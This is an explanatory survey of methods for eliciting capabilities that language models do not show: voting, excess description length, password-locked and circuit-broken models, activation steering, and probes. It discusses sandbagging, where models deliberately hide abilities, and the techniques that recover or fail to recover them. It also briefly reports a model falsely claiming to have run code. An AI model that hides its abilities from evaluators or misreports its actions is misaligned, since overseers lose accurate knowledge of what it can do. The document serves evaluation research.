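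Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected copies and took a vote as before. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this raised the score on MATH500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for random weight changes and 77.7% for an ordinary majority vote with no selection. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the ordinary vote scored highest, at 92.1%.

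So generating varied answers and taking a vote explains most of the effect in a strong model. Selection mattered more in weaker models, because a vote among mostly bad answers helps little. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the thicket isn't needed to explain the scores, but they don't rule out that it exists.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the number of specialists. It tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models and kept the best 20 from each. In 12 of the models, some of the 20 still beat the original on new school arithmetic questions, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. Many of the others had probably been lucky on the first set of questions, as the best of many prompts often is.

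Whichever explanation is right, the selection can teach the model little. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 takes only log₂ 5,000, or about 12 bits, of information from the questions. Choosing 50 of them takes about 400 bits, the equivalent of 50 characters of plain text. That is enough to identify an existing ability but hardly enough to describe a method for solving competition problems.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, limited the information in another way, by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from training them all, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, and they may have stored much less from the training examples.

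### Counting the information in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model takes in. They begin from the problem that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same score before fine-tuning and the same score after it. What differs is how much information the training has to supply. Excess description length (EDL) is

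EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example. L is the finished model's average error on new examples. All errors are in bits, so if the model gave the correct answer a probability of one quarter, its error is 2.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical untrained models and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers, which she sends to Bob one by one in a code that uses few bits for answers the model rates as likely and many for unlikely ones. After each answer, both train their models on it in exactly the same way, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice. The sum in brackets is the total length of her messages. Sending the same number of new answers with the trained model would still take nL bits, so the difference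 between the two totals is what the model learned about the task in general.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with an error of 2 bits, and both finish with an error of 0.2.

- The first model gets down to 0.2 after five examples. The messages total 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.2 = 209 bits, so its EDL is 209 − 200 = 9 bits.
- The second model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, with an average error of 1.1. The messages total 1,100 bits, so its EDL is 900 bits.

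The first model probably needed only to find out what the questions were asking for, while the second had to learn the subject.

If the training answers are random, EDL is zero on average. The model may memorise them, but that doesn't help with new questions. When training teaches a new ability, the information gained per example can rise as the model learns the last missing pieces. For example, if a task involves 100 rules that come up equally often, it takes about 520 random examples on average to see every rule once. When the ability is already there, the first few examples may supply nearly all the information.

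If a model has to learn to begin with "The answer is", it takes in a lot of information at the start that has nothing to do with the subject, and EDL counts this too. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training procedure, including the size of the weight update after each example, and no fixed number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching one.

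*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models of several sizes and families, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example could be enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model that lacked the knowledge to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments that varied what the model knew beforehand support the view that prior knowledge causes the difference.

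This result is more useful for safety testing than a pass@k curve. If a few examples can bring out a dangerous ability, almost anyone with access to the weights could do it, so a low score before fine-tuning offers little reassurance. But Donoway and colleagues define EDL for training on correct answers. RLVR only grades answers that the model wrote itself, so EDL doesn't directly settle the dispute over what RLVR adds.

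### How much remains to be elicited

Some researchers think that large-scale reinforcement learning has closed much of the elicitation gap on tasks that a program can check. Developers now spend heavily on training models for these tasks, and the training brings much of the improvement that used to come from clever prompts. The claim applies to ordinary computing budgets, since much larger ones still raise some scores.

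Ji and colleagues' results fit this view. Their version of power sampling raised the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 36.2% to 46.4%. For a version of the same model already trained with GRPO, it raised the score only from 49.2% to 50.2%. METR's finding that elaborate scaffolds gave no significant advantage over its own simple ones also fits this view.

Other researchers reply that people kept discovering what GPT-3 could do long after its release, and that companies now move on to the next model before anyone has studied the current one thoroughly. If nobody can name a better method today, that is weak evidence that nobody will find one in three years. A fair test would be to see whether current methods, without extensive retraining, can bring the best models of a year ago up to the current level. Sceptics of a large gap between what models can do and what they have been shown to do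 doubt this would work, because in their experience the older models' failures look like limits of reasoning.

The gap may be much wider on tasks that no program can check, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy or running a small business. One proposal is to estimate it by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do these tasks as well as it does comparable tasks in programming or mathematics. The estimate is meant as a cautious upper limit. It is probably far too high for many tasks, since skill at proofs, for example, may not carry over to negotiation. It could also be too low for tasks that models learn better from ordinary text than from checked problems.

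Power sampling needs no checker, so it can be tried on tasks that lack one. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score against GPT-4 Turbo from 7.1% to 8.6%, while GRPO training on mathematics raised it to 7.6%. Both gains are small, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The results for messages to people in crisis in *DistressBench* suggest that models have abilities still to be elicited, because they could usually recognise the better reply once they knew the criterion. Training could reward such replies only if the grader were reliable, and for the hardest of these tasks even human experts may be unable to tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one.

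## Experiments on abilities that outputs do not show

In most elicitation experiments, nobody knows what score perfect elicitation would reach, so nobody can tell how much ability a method has missed. To get around this, some researchers train a model to hide an ability they know it has, then test which methods bring it out. Others look for knowledge in the network's internal activity instead of its answers.

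### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a model with 7 billion weights that was good at programming learned to imitate the poor programs of a model with 1 billion weights when the password was missing. Anyone without the password would have seen only poor programs, but the researchers could add it to find out how well the model could program.

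They then tried to recover the skill without the password. A method's success can be expressed as the share of the gap it closes,

(e − w)/(s − w),

where w is the score without the password, s is the score with it, and e is the score after elicitation. If these are 20%, 80% and 74%, the method has closed 90% of the gap.

Fine-tuning on good examples closed nearly all the gap in programming, competition mathematics and MMLU, but not in explaining programming errors. When the task required a long answer, a single example often recovered most of the skill. One program can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability that was already there. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is one of four letters and so supplies at most two bits of information.

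Examples from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others. Unlocking even spread between mathematics and programming, including when each had its own password. But training on answers from an older model that was often wrong left the locked models well short of their real ability, however many examples they saw. This is a problem when testing a model that is better than any person or model available to write the examples.

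Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback was whether each answer was right or wrong. It recovered most of the programming skill but did worse in mathematics, where the model, imitating a very weak mathematician, gave too few right answers to reward. GRPO has the same limitation with problems that a model never solves.

### Harder locks and changes to internal activity

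*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, added a harder kind of lock called circuit-breaking, which trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability behind both kinds of lock, but *steering*, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the harder lock. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers can access the weights.

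*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) tested several methods on the same two kinds of locked model. The paper's own method acts on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. It links heads whose activity rises and falls together across many questions, and sorts them into groups. It then picks the heads that lose the most links within their group when the ability is hidden, and either switches them off or trains a small adjustment to their output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the base and instruction-trained ("chat") versions of the language model Mistral.

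| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise added to all weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

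The locked models had learned to give wrong answers, so they could score below the 25% expected from guessing. A rise from 15% to 25% would therefore not be evidence of knowledge.

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password locks, given Greenblatt and colleagues' results, probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main comparisons. Multiple-choice questions seem to need far more. Adjusting selected heads worked much better with so few examples, but on the password locks, putting five examples in the prompt did about as well without access to the network's internals. Adjusting heads had a clear advantage only on the circuit-broken chat model, and even there it reached just 39%.

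The choice of heads seems to matter. In a separate test, an instruction in the prompt suppressed the ability of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, which then scored about 24% on MMLU. Switching off the selected heads raised the score to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, challenge the finding that steering fails. At each layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point h in a space with many dimensions. Le and colleagues recorded this point with and without the password on about 40 questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, and h·v measures how far along it the activity lies. They then replaced h with

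h − (h·v)v + tv,

which sets the position along v to t and leaves everything else alone. For t they used the average position when the password was present. They did this at only a few layers, because changing all of them often worked less well.

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Moving the activity gradually from one to the other had little effect until about 61% of the way along, at roughly +31, where accuracy jumped. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why it closed a third of the gap in this model. Adding a fixed amount can also fail to move the activity far enough.

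Setting the position to t closed 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103%, and random noise closed at most 3%. In three of the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, setting the position to t closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap.

These results depend on recordings of the model's activity when it is given its password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, and they could come from a different subject. But without the password, Le and colleagues closed only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided using the password by writing the start of an answer for the model and treating the resulting activity as a stand-in for the unlocked state.

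Le and colleagues' method also failed against circuit-breaking. On a released circuit-broken model, it seemed to close 89% of the gap when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, but 35% when the model had to write coherent text. A test based only on answer letters can therefore make an ability look restored when the model still can't use it properly.

### Planted and natural hiding

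Most of the abilities that ordinary tests miss were not hidden deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. The planted ability depends only on whether the prompt contains a password, whereas a natural ability may depend on its context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models specifically on the hidden skill, which probably made it easier to recover. Finally, a locked model imitating a weak one still gets some answers right, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reward.

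They checked whether locks are easy to undo only because fine-tuning adds them at the end. They trained very small networks, locked from the start of training, to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many examples as unlocking networks locked after training, but the number was still small.

Le and colleagues found that a direction taken from models instructed to hide an ability recovered almost none of that ability in models trained to hide it. Both ways of hiding were artificial, and a method that works on one of them may also fail on an ability that is hidden naturally. But if a method fails even when researchers have hidden an ability in a simple way, testers have good reason not to rely on it. A model might also underperform deliberately, and experiments with passwords can't show how well these methods would work in that case.

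There is some evidence that planted and natural hiding have something in common. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn a behaviour unusually easily because they already have it. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of the behaviour but let only 3% to 25% of the trainable weights change. Like excess description length, this measures how little it takes for a model to show a behaviour.

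Models with a planted behaviour learned it faster than otherwise similar models without it, even when ten prompting methods couldn't distinguish the two. The test also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. One Qwen model occasionally claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. When trained to make such claims with only 5% of its weights free to change, it reached 64% of the score it got with all of them free. It reached 0% for two behaviours it had never been seen to show, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. But these behaviours are tendencies rather than abilities, since almost any model can write an angry reply. Other researchers had already found the naturally occurring behaviours, so the test hasn't yet uncovered an unknown one.

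Image generation provides a clearer case of an ability that nobody deliberately hid. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained five small networks on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the networks had never seen. With an ordinary prompt, some of the networks produced them after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers either strengthened the part of the internal activity that represents "blue" or exaggerated the colour in the prompt, all five networks produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

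The extra "blue" can't have supplied the ability by itself, because it didn't work earlier in training. Park and colleagues conclude that the networks first learned to combine size and colour, and only later to connect the prompt to this ability. To check, they took the part of a fully trained network that reads the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same network. The altered versions could follow ordinary prompts if they came from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work, or later.

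The same thing happened with photographs of faces. A network trained without pictures of women in hats never produced them from an ordinary prompt in 2 million training steps, but it could when the researchers changed its internal activity. This supports the distinction between competence and performance in a case where nobody set out to create a difference between them. But the pictures were tiny and the concepts were few and separate, so the experiment can't show how often large language models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

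### Facts that a model never states

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal activity, without changing the network itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, checks whether a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe to test whether language models encode facts that don't appear in their outputs. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions each, about people's spouses, the authors of books, the makers of products and musicians' record labels. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the listed correct answer never came up, the researchers added it to the set.

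They pair each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the probe or from the model's output probabilities. For example, they asked Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

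| Source of the score | Pairs in the right order | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe of internal activity | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across the three models, the probe showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs. This difference is relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

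On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling is therefore of little use for these facts, although it brings out much ability in mathematics and programming. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, since a correct answer placed at random among 100 wrong ones would come first only 1% of the time.

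The 40% figure overstates how hidden some of the knowledge is. Asking a model whether an answer was true always revealed more of its knowledge than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, much as models in *DistressBench* could recognise better replies than they had written. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with only three output-based methods and didn't try to find the best prompt, so better questions might close more of the gap. The added answers came from a database, while the model had generated the others, so they may also have stood out for reasons other than being correct.

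The probe also missed many correct answers that the models had produced, perhaps because some were lucky guesses. When it chose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, whereas a judge who knew the right answers would have reached 44.3%. Adding the correct answers that never came up raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance.

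### What a request requires

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) compared a probe with models' ability to describe users' requests. The experiment classified each request by whether it needs outside information, needs calculation or other processing, and changes anything in the world. A request for the symbol for iron meets none of these criteria, while a request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest meets all three.

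For each of four models, they trained linear probes on the model's activity just before it began to reply to 1,600 requests, and tested the probes on 920 others. They also gave the models the definitions and four examples and asked them to classify the same 920 requests. A further 220 requests had misleading wording. In one, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. This sounds like a request for live information but contains its own answer. The table gives the percentage of requests classified correctly in all three respects. The first two rows show the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

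| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activity | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Asking the model | 68.0 | not reported |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |

The word counter scored 83% without using the model's internal activity, so the wording of a request is enough to predict most of the answer. The probe's 22-point lead on misleading requests is better evidence that the activity contains information beyond the choice of words, though the probe still got two in five of those requests wrong.

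The gap of 26 points between the probe and the model's own answers is harder to interpret. The probe learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled examples, while the model was given four. The model did almost as well as the probe (98% against 99%) at judging whether a request would change anything, which is fairly obvious. It did much worse (79% against 97%) at judging whether a request needed outside information, which depends more on the researchers' definitions. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt or further training might help the models give the right labels.

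### Whether the probe did the work

The main objection to all such experiments is that a probe may learn the task itself. A powerful enough probe could learn grammar from activity that only records which words are in a sentence, just as a program can learn to recognise faces from photographs even though the camera that took them can't recognise anyone.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has learned to identify nouns and verbs. In the *control task*, the researchers give each word a fixed random label, such as 3 for "cat" and 7 for "run", and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the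 control task.

If a probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs and 92% on random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, and its success may come from the probe's own capacity to learn. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as larger probes and were more selective.

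Researchers can also design controls for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought would lead to a right answer when transplanted. States from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using only a state's position. The control shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

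However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe learned the task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other comparison suggested that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a network's activity contains nothing that helps with random labels. The activity does record which word is present, and a probe can use that to look up the label.

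The objection applies much less to *Inside-Out* than to *Structured but Silent*. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on different facts, and a probe can't learn who wrote one book from examples about other books. It can learn a general rule for recognising answers that the model treats as true, but the facts must come from the model. Choo and colleagues' categories follow general rules, so their probe could have learned those rules from its 1,600 examples and applied them to any information about the words in the model's activity. They compared the probe with classifiers that used only the text, but did not report a control task with random labels.

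Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model can use it. For example, Choo and colleagues didn't test whether their models use this information when choosing a tool. To find out, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and see whether the model's choices change with it, as Park and colleagues did with the colour of a circle.
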